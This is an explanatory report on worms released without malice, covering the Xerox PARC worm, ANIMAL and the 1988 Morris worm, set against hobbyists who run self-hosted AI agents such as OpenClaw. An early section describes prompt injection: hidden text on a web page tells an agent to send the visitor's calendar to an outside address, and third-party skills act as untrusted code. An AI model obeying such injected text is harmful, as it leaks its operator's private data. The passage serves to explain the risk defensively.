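# Worms released without malice, and what they teach about hobbyists who run autonomous agents

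## What a worm is, what an agent is, and what counts as non-malicious

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine or account to another, usually over a network. Criminals and governments have written many worms. A smaller number came from students and programmers who had no plan to rob or sabotage anyone. They were curious, thought it would be funny, wanted to prove a point about security, or hoped to repair other people's machines. Some of their worms still did a great deal of damage.

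Since late 2025 a new group of hobbyists has been running AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or an email account. Most of them mean no harm either. An agent does not ordinarily copy itself, so it is not a worm, and the comparison has limits. But in both cases someone without bad intentions starts a program that then acts on its own, in places its owner cannot fully see. How much the older cases can teach about the newer ones depends partly on using a few terms precisely.

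### Worms, viruses and payloads

*A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) defines a worm as a program that spreads itself across a network by exploiting security or policy flaws in widely used services. The US government's glossary definition, reprinted in IADC Lexicon's *Worm*, describes a worm as "self-contained", which is usually what distinguishes it from a virus. A virus attaches itself to something such as a file or a disk and needs people to move that thing around.

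A worm spreads from one computer or account to another without anyone's help. For example, a chat account might message every contact while its owner is asleep, and the message might take over each contact's account and do the same again. A virus usually needs a person to carry it, as when someone takes an infected memory stick to the next desk and plugs it in. The common viruses of the early 1990s travelled this way on floppy disks. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, drew on IBM's records from several hundred thousand PCs and found that the ten most prevalent viruses all infected the part of a disk that a computer reads at startup.

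Weaver and colleagues admit that the line is blurry. Their taxonomy covers email worms such as Melissa and ILOVEYOU, which did nothing until the recipient opened an attachment. People commonly call these programs worms too, and the broad sense is more useful because a program that needs one click per victim can still spread very widely.

The payload is whatever a worm or virus does on a machine apart from spreading. White and colleagues describe two from the floppy-disk era. Stoned displayed the message "Your PC is now Stoned!" about one time in eight that someone started a computer from an infected diskette. Michelangelo overwrote parts of the hard disk if someone started the computer on March 6. But according to Weaver and colleagues, by far the most common payload is none at all, or one that doesn't work. Worms with broken payloads survive because a bug in the payload doesn't stop them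 from spreading, as a bug in the spreading code usually would.

A worm with no payload can still do harm. Its copies use up processor time and network capacity, which is how the Morris worm of 1988 did its damage. The SirCam email worm leaked private documents because it attached random files from the victim's computer to the messages it sent. Weaver and colleagues call this "inadvertent espionage".

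### Agents, operators, skills and prompt injection

People used the word "agent" for years without agreeing on what it meant. The software developer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions from people online. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he settled on a short one: a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model selects an action, the software around it carries the action out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. The loop continues until the model reaches the goal or something else stops it. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only produces text for a person to read, an agent can act over many steps without anyone approving each one.

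Suppose a woman sets up an agent on an old laptop and asks it to book dinner for four on Friday. It checks her calendar, searches for restaurants, fills in a reservation form and messages her friends. She is the operator, the person who sets up an agent and keeps it running. Because the agent runs on a machine that she controls, it is a self-hosted agent. (The language model itself often runs on a company's servers, and the laptop sends it requests.)

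To deal with the reservation site, she might install a skill, an add-on that gives the agent instructions or tools for a particular task. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical skill as having three layers: a description of when the skill applies, written instructions for doing the job, and supporting material such as scripts and templates. Many skills are written by strangers, as phone apps are, but the agent picks when to use a skill and what to combine it with. TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?* notes that the documentation for OpenClaw, the best-known self-hosted agent, tells users to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and to read them before switching them on.

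Suppose the restaurant's web page contains a line of hidden text telling any AI system that reads it to send the visitor's calendar to some address. If the agent does so, it has fallen for a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an operator asks for a summary of a web page and hidden text on the page changes the task. This can happen without anyone breaking into the laptop, because the page and the operator's request both reach the model as text, and the model may fail to distinguish between them.

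A self-hosted agent can typically reach most of what its operator can. OpenClaw, a free program released in November 2025, works with the machine's files, the web browser and the command line, a text interface that can run almost any program. People talk to it through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and it keeps a long-term memory of earlier conversations. *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious skills, mentions users who have connected their agents to workplace chat, financial accounts and social media. OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, part of the project's documentation, states that the assistant can run arbitrary commands and message anyone on the channels it has access to. The default settings assume a single trusted operator and let commands run on the machine without approval, which the developers defend as a deliberate choice. Anyone who can message such an agent can use its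 powers. The same document explains that most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

People give agents this access at home because the uses they want depend on it. *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) lists sending email, buying concert tickets and booking tables among those uses, and all of them require access to accounts. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman that more access makes these systems "more fun and interesting" and also more dangerous. An operator who locks the agent out of mail, files and the web is safer but loses most of the reason for running it.

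### Motive, recklessness and harm

A release counts as non-malicious if, on the available evidence, its author did not aim to steal, destroy or extort. This definition covers several quite different motives.

Curiosity is the best-known non-malicious motive. Weaver and colleagues list "experimental curiosity" first among the motives and describe the Morris worm as an experiment that escaped. Their list doesn't include jokes, though Stoned's message certainly looks like one. A demonstration is meant to show other people that something can happen. Bob Thomas wrote Creeper, an early and fairly innocent example, at the research company BBN in 1971. It moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and a later version by Ray Tomlinson also copied itself.

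Repair is the strangest of the four. In 2001 the Code Red worms attacked web servers running Microsoft software, and one programmer responded with an "anti-worm" called CRClean, which was never released. When a machine infected with Code Red II tried to attack it, CRClean was supposed to break into that machine, remove Code Red II and install itself without the owner's permission.

People mix these motives, and it is often hard to know which one was at work because the main evidence tends to be what the worm's author said afterwards. By then the author may be facing a judge, an employer or a reporter, and has good reason to sound harmless. The account may be true, but it isn't enough on its own, and the other evidence has its own problems. For example, Weaver and colleagues also attribute ILOVEYOU to curiosity because its author, a student, had proposed it as a thesis project before its release.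 The proposal shows that the student was interested in the technique, but it is much weaker evidence of why the program ended up on other people's computers.

A worm's code can also mislead about its author's intent. Code Red was programmed to stop spreading at a set time and then attack the White House website (Moore and Shannon, 2001, *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*), so a built-in stopping time doesn't show that an author was cautious. A missing payload is weak evidence of harmless intent, because the author may have intended one and failed to make it work. Messages sent before the release and the author's actions in the first hours after it are probably better evidence, where records of them survive.

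An author who was only curious and meant no harm may still have been reckless, that is, gone ahead despite knowing of a serious risk to others. Someone who lets off fireworks in a dry forest may want only a good show. How much harm a release does is a separate question, and the amount can be smaller or larger than expected. Michelangelo's author built it to wipe data, and newspapers predicted millions of ruined machines for March 6, 1992. White and colleagues estimated that about as many computers would lose their disks to ordinary hardware failure that day as to the virus. Code Red did little to the servers it infected, but its probes crashed printers, routers and home modems that it could not infect.

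### The arithmetic of spread

Authors of worms have often been wrong about how far their programs would go, and a little arithmetic helps to explain why. The number that matters is the average number of new copies each copy makes, usually written R. In its simplest form

R = contacts × chance that each contact succeeds

where "contacts" means all the machines or accounts that one copy tries before someone removes it. The first copy is generation zero, the copies it makes are generation one, and so on. As long as nothing else changes, the expected size of generation n is R multiplied by itself n times.

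Two worms might look nearly identical to their author but spread very differently. In an invented example, each copy of either worm contacts ten machines. If 5% of contacts succeed, R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is 0.5. The expected sizes of the generations are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to one, so a release leads on average to a single further copy. If 20% succeed, R is 2 and the expected size doubles each generation, reaching 1,024 new copies in the tenth and about 2,000 in total.

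The dividing line is exactly 1. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, treat the early phase of an outbreak as a family tree in which each copy has a random number of offspring, and show that the outbreak is certain to die out only if the average is 1 or less. Above 1 it may still die out by luck. In the invented example with R at 2, the first copy fails on all ten contacts about 11% of the time. The chance q that the whole line dies out sooner or later is a bit higher, because every contact must either fail or start a line that itself dies out:

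q = (0.8 + 0.2q)¹⁰

The solution below 1 is about 0.16, so roughly one release in six would die out. An experimenter who saw that happen could easily conclude that the program was safe.

A worm can spread even if almost all its tries fail, as long as it makes enough of them. Code Red picked internet addresses at random, and Sellke and colleagues put the number of vulnerable machines at about 360,000 out of some 4.3 billion addresses, so only about one try in 12,000 could succeed. But any copy that made more than 11,930 tries would on average produce more than one new copy, and a computer can make that many quickly. This threshold doesn't depend on speed, since a slow copy that nobody finds for a month can make as many tries as a fast one that lasts an hour.

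This is why early removal works so well. Suppose each copy of the invented worm contacts one machine a day for ten days, still with a 20% chance of infecting it each time, so that R is 2. If owners find and delete each copy after four days, R falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks, even though nobody has fixed the underlying weakness. White and colleagues describe the same thing in terms of a "birth rate" and a "death rate". In their simulation of 100 machines, an infection whose birth rate was five times its death rate rose to a high level and stayed there, while one whose birth rate was 10% below its death rate reached a few machines and vanished. The death rate depends heavily on whether people notice the infection, so a prank that displays something on the screen should, other things being equal, die out sooner than a silent program.

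R also falls as the pool of targets shrinks. Epidemiologists distinguish the basic reproduction number, which assumes that everyone is susceptible, from the effective one, which falls as fewer susceptible people remain. Once half of the invented worm's possible targets are infected or patched, only 10% of contacts succeed, R drops from 2 to 1, and growth stops. Reaching 1,024 copies in the tenth generation therefore requires a pool much larger than 2,000 machines. The pool can also run out locally. White and colleagues found that when people share software mostly within small circles, growth can be slow, even nearly linear.

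Moore and Shannon recorded exponential growth in Code Red infections on July 19, 2001, from about 11:00 to 16:30 UTC, with more than 2,000 new machines infected a minute at the peak. Growth then slowed because targets were becoming scarce and because administrators patched, restarted or disconnected many of the infected machines during the day. The worm still infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

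*Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) stresses that R0 does not measure how fast an infection spreads or how severe it is. R0 depends on who meets whom as well as on the infection itself, and the paper cites a review with feasible values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3. Similarly, a worm's author can choose how many contacts each copy attempts, but the chance of success depends on how strangers have set up their machines, and a test on a few home computers gives very little idea of that chance.

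## The Xerox PARC worm, around 1979

The first programs called worms ran with permission. John Shoch and Jon Hupp wrote them at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California to get useful work out of computers that stood idle at night. One of their early tests crashed machines all over the building. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes the failure, but is mostly about how well the idea worked.

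The paper gives no date for that night. The Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Computer History* places the worm in 1979, while *Happy birthday Morris worm* (McJones, 2019) dates the programs to around 1979 and 1980. The first version of the paper, *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980), is dated May 1980, and its abstract already describes several finished applications, so most of the work was over by then.

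### Useful work on idle machines

PARC had more than 100 Altos, an early kind of personal computer, on a local network. Cox's *Worms and Distributed Computations* (2008) explains that an Alto had room in memory for only one program at a time, so people tended to close their programs before going home. The machine then usually ran a memory test overnight. Shoch and Hupp saw the Altos as a single idle computer with 100 processors. They named their programs "worms" after the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a program that runs loose through a network and that nobody can kill. One researcher called the PARC worms vampires because they came out at night.

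A PARC worm was one computation spread over several machines, and Shoch and Hupp called the part on each machine a segment. Each segment stored the number of machines the worm should occupy and a list of the other segments. Suppose that number is three, and someone comes in early and restarts one of the three Altos. The other two segments stop receiving regular status reports from the third. After a while they treat it as lost, remove it from their lists and determine which of them will find a replacement. The chosen segment queries one Alto after another until it finds an idle one, then sends it a request to restart and load a copy of the program. The worm then has three segments again, one of them on a new machine.

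A PARC worm that was working properly grew to its set size and stayed there. R was then about 1, because one new segment replaced each one that left. *White Worms Don't Work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006) calls the design "mobile without duplication".

The worm didn't break into anything, because nobody could force an Alto to restart over the network. The machine had to accept the request, and its user could reclaim it at any time by restarting it. The museum's timeline mentions an unintended effect of "invading networked computers", which is misleading because the machines had reported that they were free. Shoch and Hupp also had to win the confidence of the people whose Altos they borrowed. Someone might have left a disk in the drive, and writing on it would have been "a profoundly antisocial act", so they built the worm without the software needed to use a disk. They could then assure users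 that a worm put their disks at no more risk than the nightly memory test did.

They built five applications. The simplest, the Existential Worm, did nothing except keep itself running, and they gave its segments a timer that made them quit at random so that the replacement procedure would run often. The Billboard Worm put a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another worm was an alarm clock that telephoned people at times they chose, and it copied the list of calls to every segment so that one crash couldn't erase it. In the fourth, a controlling machine divided the frames of a computer animation among the worm's machines.

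The fifth was probably the most practical. Some pairs of Altos made more errors than others when they exchanged data, and finding the bad pairs meant running a test on every available machine at once. Starting that many copies by hand would have been tedious. A three-segment worm could load the test onto as many as 120 machines, and one run covered 11,396 pairings of sender and receiver.

### The night the test went wrong

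Early in the experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight on a few machines, just to test the control mechanism. In the morning they found dozens of Altos crashed. Restarting them didn't help, because a restarted Alto would run its memory test for a moment, then load the program from a surviving segment of the worm and crash again.

The researchers couldn't tell which machines were still running segments of the worm. They also couldn't go around and switch off every Alto, because the building was large and some of the machines were in rooms that were locked that morning.

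Shoch and Hupp had already written an emergency stop into the worm, out of what they call an "ill-formed but very real concern". A separate control program could send a message over the network telling every running segment to stop, whatever it was doing. They sent it, and all worm activity ceased. They hadn't foreseen this particular failure, but the stop worked without anyone knowing what had gone wrong. This is the earliest case in this report with a stop mechanism, a way prepared in advance to halt every running copy of a program.

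Their explanation of the cause is much less certain than their report of what they saw that morning. They "speculated" that a copy of the program had been corrupted while moving between machines, so that its startup code no longer worked. Each newly recruited Alto would then have crashed at once, leaving the worm a segment short and still looking for another. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that they don't yet fully understand how worms came to grow out of control.

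If the guess is right, the worm did its damage while making hardly any working copies. A surviving segment would keep recruiting machines until the worm reached its full size, which it never could because every recruit crashed. An author who worried only about too many copies might well have missed this problem.

People retelling the story often say the worm crashed about 100 computers. The figure comes from Shoch and Hupp, who write that stopping the worm left "100 dead machines scattered around the building". But they also say they found "dozens" when they arrived, and they give no count or log for either number. They also use 100 as a round figure for the size of the whole network. The safest reading is that the worm crashed most of the Altos at PARC, possibly including some that went down during the morning. In an *LA Times* retelling, extracted by Linux Today, PARC had 200 Altos, so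 100 would be about half of them.

The worm caused only a morning's disruption and some embarrassment. The "dead" Altos had crashed and couldn't be reached over the network, but anyone could restart them in person. Shoch and Hupp report no lost files and say they never identified a case in which a worm tried to write to a local disk.

### Why the number of copies is hard to control

Shoch and Hupp say the biggest problem in managing a worm is controlling its growth while keeping it stable. Each segment has to work out from messages whether the others are still running, but a missing message could mean either that another segment has died or that the message got lost. A segment that presumes death too quickly will recruit replacements the worm doesn't need, while waiting too long leaves the worm short of machines, which is how some of the early worms "withered and died".

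A worm can also grow when every segment is working properly. Shoch and Hupp give the example of a worm with two segments at opposite ends of a network cable. If someone temporarily disconnects a device in the middle, each segment stops receiving messages from the other and starts a replacement on another machine. There are now two worms of two segments each, and when the cable is reconnected, the program occupies four machines instead of two. A connection that carries messages in only one direction can cause similar trouble, because one segment still receives messages while the other does not and looks for a replacement. A test on a small network where nothing fails would not reveal either problem.

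The remedies were mostly extra checks. Segments exchanged more information about their state, although the number of messages rises quickly as segments are added. If each of n segments reports to all the others, every round takes n × (n − 1) messages, which is 6 for three segments and 9,900 for a hundred. A segment that kept having trouble receiving reports would treat itself as faulty and shut down. Shoch and Hupp also ran a separate program, the "worm watcher", which monitored the network from outside the worm. It could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a limit, and it kept a log that helped them work out afterwards what had happened. They report that after the initial test period the worms ran flawlessly until someone deliberately stopped them, and that one ran for more than a month.

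Weaver and Ellis think the paper "only touched on the real limitations". They have in mind bugs that make a program multiply when it should only move, or that disrupt a whole network. The criticism is a little harsh, since Shoch and Hupp describe a failure of roughly this kind in their own work. But they treat it as an engineering problem they had largely solved, and they had solved it only for machines whose users were cooperating. In 1988 the Morris worm, which failed to limit its copies, jammed computers across the United States. Shoch still defended the technique, telling Markoff (1988), in *The Computer Jam*, that worms were a powerful tool that someone had misused.

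### ANIMAL, a game that copied itself

A few years before the PARC tests, a program with no stop mechanism had spread much further and done even less harm. In *The Animal Episode*, Walker says he had written a popular guessing game for UNIVAC mainframes and was tired of mailing tapes to everyone who wanted it. In January 1975 he added a routine that copied the game into every directory the player had access to. Colleagues shared directories and computer sites exchanged tapes, so the game spread from San Francisco to a company machine near Washington, D.C., within about a week, and to numerous UNIVAC sites within a month or so. Walker had taken great care that it overwrote only older copies of itself. The worst effect he reports is that engineers who tried to start a design program sometimes got the game instead. He had also hoped to make managers think about what a less friendly author could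 have done, but most were just amused. The spread ended by accident in 1976, when a new operating system changed the tables that the routine checked before copying. The checks no longer found a safe place for the game, so the routine stopped copying it. Walker's account, told ten years later, is the main source for this story, though he says dozens of people could confirm it.

Walker's colleagues proposed getting rid of ANIMAL with a second self-copying program that would replace every copy and delete itself on a set date. Walker says this hunter program is a legend, though later versions of the story treat it as real. He had pointed out at the time that a single surviving copy of ANIMAL, perhaps on an archive tape kept for decades, could start the spread again. According to Shoch and Hupp, the ARPANET did have a hunter program, called Reaper, which moved through the network looking for copies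 of Creeper to shut down.

The PARC stop message only had to reach the worm's copies, because each one already contained the code to obey it, whereas a hunter has to find every copy. An author can't easily add that code after release. In *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, Bontchev writes that recalling all the copies of a released virus and replacing them with corrected ones is an almost untreatable problem.

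### Why the damage stayed small

The stop mechanism worked under favourable conditions. Every running segment was on a network that the control program could reach, whereas a copy of ANIMAL on a tape in a cupboard could not have received a stop message. Luck may also have helped. If corruption did cause the crashes, it damaged the part of the program that ran at startup but not the part that listened for the stop message. The message ended the spread, but people still had to restart the crashed Altos.

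Permission probably mattered just as much. Bontchev, who objects at length to supposedly beneficial viruses, lists the PARC worm among his few good examples of self-copying programs. Shoch and Hupp had no reason to hide what they were doing, so they could give the worm a central control program, have another program watch it, and agree with users that it would leave their disks alone. Someone who releases a worm onto strangers' machines can't make that kind of agreement. Weaver and Ellis argue that even people with legitimate control of the machines should use an ordinary tool for distributing software, which reaches only computers where someone has installed it.

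The setting also limited how many machines the worm could crash, but the limit was looser than "one building" suggests. PARC's networking system connected more than 1,200 machines on several dozen networks, and Shoch and Hupp discuss worms that spanned more than one network. They don't report that the faulty worm left the building, or describe a barrier that would have kept it in.

It also helped that the people who found the crashed machines had written the program, because they recognised the problem and already had a way to stop it. But they had gone home for the night, and dozens of Altos crashed before they came back. The worm watcher dealt with that weakness because it could shut down a growing worm without waiting for anyone to arrive.

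## The Morris worm, 1988

Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, released his worm on the evening of November 2, 1988. Unlike the PARC worm, it had no stop message, and the people whose machines it used had not agreed to it. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, laboratories and government agencies, and by the next morning many of them were unusable. The worm did its damage by running too many copies of itself, even though Morris had written a routine to limit the number. It did not destroy any files.

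The worm could infect only two makes of computer, and only if they ran a version of the Unix operating system derived from the one distributed by the University of California, Berkeley. It got in through flaws in two common network programs, easily guessed passwords, and trust between machines, which many users had set up so that they could log in from one familiar computer to another without a password. Some sites reported that the worm quickly broke more than half of their passwords, according to *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), the main contemporary history, by Spafford, a Purdue University computer scientist who helped to fight the worm. At least one of the software flaws had been noticed before the worm appeared. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* reports that an administrator at Santa Cruz found it after a break-in there in May 1988 and wrote to Berkeley, where nobody appreciated how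 serious it was.

### From release to cleanup

The exact time of release is uncertain. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an account from MIT, cites an analysis of Cornell's mail logs that found tests of one method of attack from October 19 onwards. According to the logs, the worm was running at 5:01 p.m. on November 2 and reached a second Cornell machine three minutes later, which may have been the release or a final test. Cornell's inquiry put the release shortly after 7:26 p.m., according to a university newspaper article that Comer (1989) circulated online as *a nice summary of the Cornell report*. *The Morris Worm*, an anniversary account, says the worm was released at about 8:30 p.m. from a computer at MIT.

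The later times are probably more accurate. Spafford's chronology would rule them out, because it lists an infection at the RAND Corporation in California at 6:30 p.m. Eastern time. But Seeley puts the same infection at 6:24 p.m. Pacific time, or 9:24 Eastern, and Eichin and Rochlis also heard that RAND was hit at nine or soon after. Spafford's entry looks like an unconverted Pacific time.

The records agree better from nine o'clock onward. Stanford found the worm at about that time. It reached Berkeley at 10:04 p.m., Princeton at 10:34 and the University of Utah at 11:49. Seeley, who worked at Utah, recorded how the department's main computer went down. Its "load average", the number of jobs waiting for the processor, was normally no higher than 2 at that time of night. It passed 5 about half an hour after the infection and reached 16 after 72 minutes. Five minutes later the machine hit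 its limit of 100 active processes and nobody could use it. An administrator, Jeff Forys, killed all the copies, but within 21 minutes the worm was back and the load had reached 27. Forys shut the machine down. After it came back up, the load reached 37 even though he was killing copies as fast as he could.

At 2:28 on Thursday morning Peter Yee, a NASA researcher working with the Berkeley group, sent the first public warning. Keith Bostic of Berkeley followed shortly before six with a fix for one of the two software flaws, and that evening he posted fixes for both. Most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening, according to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the investigative office of the US Congress. Most machines were back on the network by Tuesday, November 8, though some sites stayed off for more than three weeks. People monitoring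 the network saw the last attempted infection in early December.

### Why the copies piled up

Morris tried to limit how many copies of the worm ran on each machine, but not how many machines it infected. Each new copy looked for another copy on the same machine. If it found one, a random draw settled which would quit. About one copy in seven skipped this check and kept running. Spafford suggests that this was a defence against administrators who might run a fake copy to make the real ones quit, and that has become the accepted explanation. Seeley guessed that it was a precaution against a frozen copy.

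The expected number of permanent copies on a machine is therefore the number of arrivals divided by seven. That number is small if the worm arrives only two or three times, but one computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts from machines at Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If all of them had succeeded, they would have left about 32 permanent copies.

A worm's spread usually slows as it runs out of new machines to infect. That didn't relieve the machines already infected with the Morris worm, because copies kept attacking them. Each newly infected machine became another sender, so more copies arrived at each machine as the worm spread.

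The one-in-seven rule can hardly explain what happened at Utah by itself, though it usually gets all the blame. At the rate logged in Chicago, about 39 copies would arrive in 77 minutes, and five or six would stay permanently. Copies may have arrived several times faster at Utah, and each could start more than one process, but Seeley also found other faults in the design. A copy that lost the draw had already tried to infect another machine, and it went on guessing passwords for some time before it quit. New copies started with no record of which machines their predecessors had infected, so they often attacked the machine they had just come from.

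The check became less reliable as a machine slowed down, and copies that failed to complete it kept running. Orman (2003) notes in *The Morris Worm* that the worm therefore became worse at limiting itself as infections rose, and that a hundred or more copies could end up on one machine. Tests on a few computers at Cornell would probably not have revealed this, because the crowding became severe only once many infected machines were attacking each other.

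Once the worm was spreading, Morris had no way to intervene. Spafford found no mechanism in the code for halting it, and Orman points out that Morris couldn't follow its progress.

### What Morris was trying to do

Morris declined to speak to Cornell's investigators, on his lawyer's advice. At his trial, the defence argued that he had meant no damage. He was convicted and sentenced to probation. Fifteen years after the worm's release, Spafford wrote in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that Morris had still said nothing in public about his motive.

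The Cornell commission concluded that Morris probably meant the worm to spread widely but probably did not mean it to destroy data. It found no evidence that he wanted it to copy itself uncontrollably. It called the release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences" and accused him of reckless disregard for them. This is close to a textbook case of a reckless release without malice. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank* summarized the commission's finding that the worm was neither the creation of a genius nor the act of a criminal.

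The evidence that the worm was an experiment is reasonable but incomplete. The code contained nothing designed to damage a system, and Spafford thought its author could easily have added something if he had wanted to. A friend told *The New York Times* that it was a harmless experiment that spread too fast because of a programming error. Another friend, quoted in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, described him as a curious person who had "accidentally opened a Pandora's box". Both accounts come from friends, who are not neutral witnesses. The worm also had room to carry 20 files but used only three, which led some people to suspect that a more ambitious version was planned. Spafford also mentions comments in Morris's code that, as Cornell reported them, "suggested even more sinister possibilities". A recklessly released experiment still seems the most likely explanation, partly because Morris's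 later career gave no sign of anything worse.

In many retellings, including Signal Over Noise's *The Morris Worm*, part of an online course, Morris wanted to measure the size of the internet. To do that, he would have needed copies of the worm to report back. The worm did contain a routine that seems to have been meant to make about one copy in 15 send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley. In principle, someone there could have counted the machines that sent messages and multiplied by 15. But the routine had a bug and never sent anything, and investigators found no program at Berkeley to receive the messages. Seeley and Spafford both thought the routine might have been a decoy to throw suspicion on Berkeley.

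Much of the rest of the design is also odd for a census. A program meant only to count machines could have exited after counting each one, but this one stayed, disguised itself and kept guessing passwords. Orman thinks the main goal was to gain a foothold on as many machines as possible and run indefinitely without anyone noticing. The census story can't be ruled out, but little in the code supports it.

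According to Computerwoche, internet security experts looking back twenty years later said that Morris wanted to prove a point about security. This fits his past, since he had worked to improve security at Harvard and had written a paper on a weakness in Berkeley's networking software. But it fits less well with how he released the worm, which displayed no message. The commission also found that Morris told nobody in a position of responsibility that the worm existed.

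The launch from MIT is better evidence, but only that Morris didn't expect the owners of the infected machines to welcome his program. The MIT machine was open to outside users, and Seeley notes that its logging had been broken for two weeks. Its record of who had logged in then disappeared on Thursday morning. *The Morris Worm* says that Morris broke into an MIT computer from his terminal at Cornell to cover his tracks. If so, he expected trouble if anyone traced the program to him. That doesn't show that he wanted to crash the machines, because a person running a forbidden but harmless experiment would have had the same reason to hide.

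### How many machines, and at what cost

The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, or 10% of the internet. According to Eichin and Rochlis, this figure came from an interview a Boston television crew did at MIT on Thursday night. Two staff members said that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 had been infected. The 10% was "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole internet and got 6,000, and some then wrote "at least 6,000".

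Infection rates varied widely between sites. Staff at the research institute SRI shut down more than 120 machines and found that between a third and a half were infected, while the machines attacked at the University of Pennsylvania were not susceptible. Someone at Stanford reported that the worm had reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that was right, Stanford alone had well over a thousand infections.

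A Harvard researcher who surveyed users over the internet told GAO that the worm had affected 1,000 to 3,000 machines. The Cornell commission said only that the number was "surely in the thousands". Spafford wrote in 1991 that the worm had affected less than 5% of machines, which would be under 3,000, but in 2003 he gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000. No organisation was responsible for counting at the time, and nobody can do it now, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of a few thousand.

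The cost estimates are even further apart. The Harvard researcher put the total between $100,000 and $10 million. The bottom of that range must be too low, because two government laboratories alone estimated their combined losses at $172,500, mostly in staff time. GAO obtained figures of $72,500 from NASA's Ames Research Center and $100,000 from Lawrence Livermore.

At the other extreme, a computer security industry association estimated the cost at about $96 million. Zalud (1989), in *Viruses*, gives that figure and a count of 6,200 infected machines, which works out to roughly $15,500 per machine. The Cornell commission called the estimate "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving", since the association's members sold protection against such programs. A total in the low millions seems plausible, but it depends mainly on how many people worked on the problem and for how many days, which hardly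 anyone recorded.

### How volunteers contained it

Many administrators reacted by unplugging their machines from the internet. The Defense Communications Agency did the same on a larger scale, closing the mail links between the ARPANET and the military's Milnet from late Thursday morning until Friday. Cutting a connection leaves fewer machines that a copy of the worm can reach, even if nobody yet understands how the worm works.

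The fixes travelled over the same network as the worm. At 3:10 on Thursday morning, Pascal Chesnais of MIT's Media Lab posted a notice refusing all outside mail until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email". Eric Allman, who wrote one of the two flawed programs, complained in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that disconnecting broke the main channel of communication and slowed recovery. MIT's central network staff never cut the university's outside connections.

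Overloaded machines also delayed the news. On Thursday morning, Purdue's computers were too slow for Spafford to read Bostic's warning. He took the slowness for a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. After reading the warning, he forwarded it to more than 30 administrators and several mailing lists, but his 8:18 a.m. message didn't reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m.

The most useful message sent that night was the last to arrive. Morris telephoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who at 3:34 a.m. posted an anonymous warning that a virus might be loose, with an apology and three steps for stopping it. According to Seeley, it was the first message to explain the second software flaw, which people at MIT and Purdue worked out only that evening. But it had to pass through a relay computer whose managers had shut it down to fight the worm. Eichin and Rochlis describe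 a 20-hour delay there, but the timestamps they reprint show a delay of nearly 47 hours. The message reached the relay at 3:47 a.m. on Thursday and the next computer at 2:23 a.m. on Saturday, Eastern time. By then, Bostic had already posted his final set of fixes, on Friday afternoon.

Telephones still worked, and the people fighting the worm used them constantly. At 6:45 on Thursday morning, Clifford Stoll of Harvard called the government's National Computer Security Center, where Morris's father was chief scientist. The Cornell commission judged that Morris had made only "minimal efforts" to halt the worm after releasing it.

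Volunteers did most of the work of stopping the worm. They had to find out how it got in and whether it was secretly altering files, as many administrators feared. Groups at MIT and Berkeley captured copies and translated the machine code back into code a programmer could read. They shared results as they worked, and both had largely finished by Friday morning. They confirmed from the code that the worm deleted nothing except its own temporary files. Others at Purdue found and tested a simple way to block infection without changing the affected software, and Spafford started a mailing list that grew to more than 300 people.

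By luck, Berkeley's annual Unix workshop opened that Thursday, so about 40 important administrators and supporters were in town, though they were away from their own machines as those failed. Much effort was still wasted. Edward Wang of Berkeley had worked out the second flaw by about eight on Thursday morning, but the colleague he wrote to didn't read the message for some 12 hours. A mail error kept Purdue's explanation from leaving the campus, and the fixes Bostic posted that evening were corrupted on the way to many sites. Los Alamos had no Unix expert on hand, and researchers there received conflicting advice and struggled to tell which fix to trust.

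About 50 people met at the National Computer Security Center on November 8 to review the incident. They concluded that the quick response was almost entirely due to an informal network of Unix programmers, and they recommended a permanent centre for emergencies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then founded the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. GAO dates this to mid-November, while Spafford says a separate break-in on November 29 prompted DARPA to act. The accounts conflict, though the plan may have existed before the break-in made it urgent. CERT began with a staff of five and more than 100 specialists on call. It could only make recommendations, but it gave administrators somewhere to report suspicious activity at any hour.

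### The argument that the worm did some good

Some of Morris's defenders argued that he had done everyone a favour by exposing neglected flaws. A few said that he deserved a reward, and that the manufacturers and owners of the infected machines deserved the punishment.

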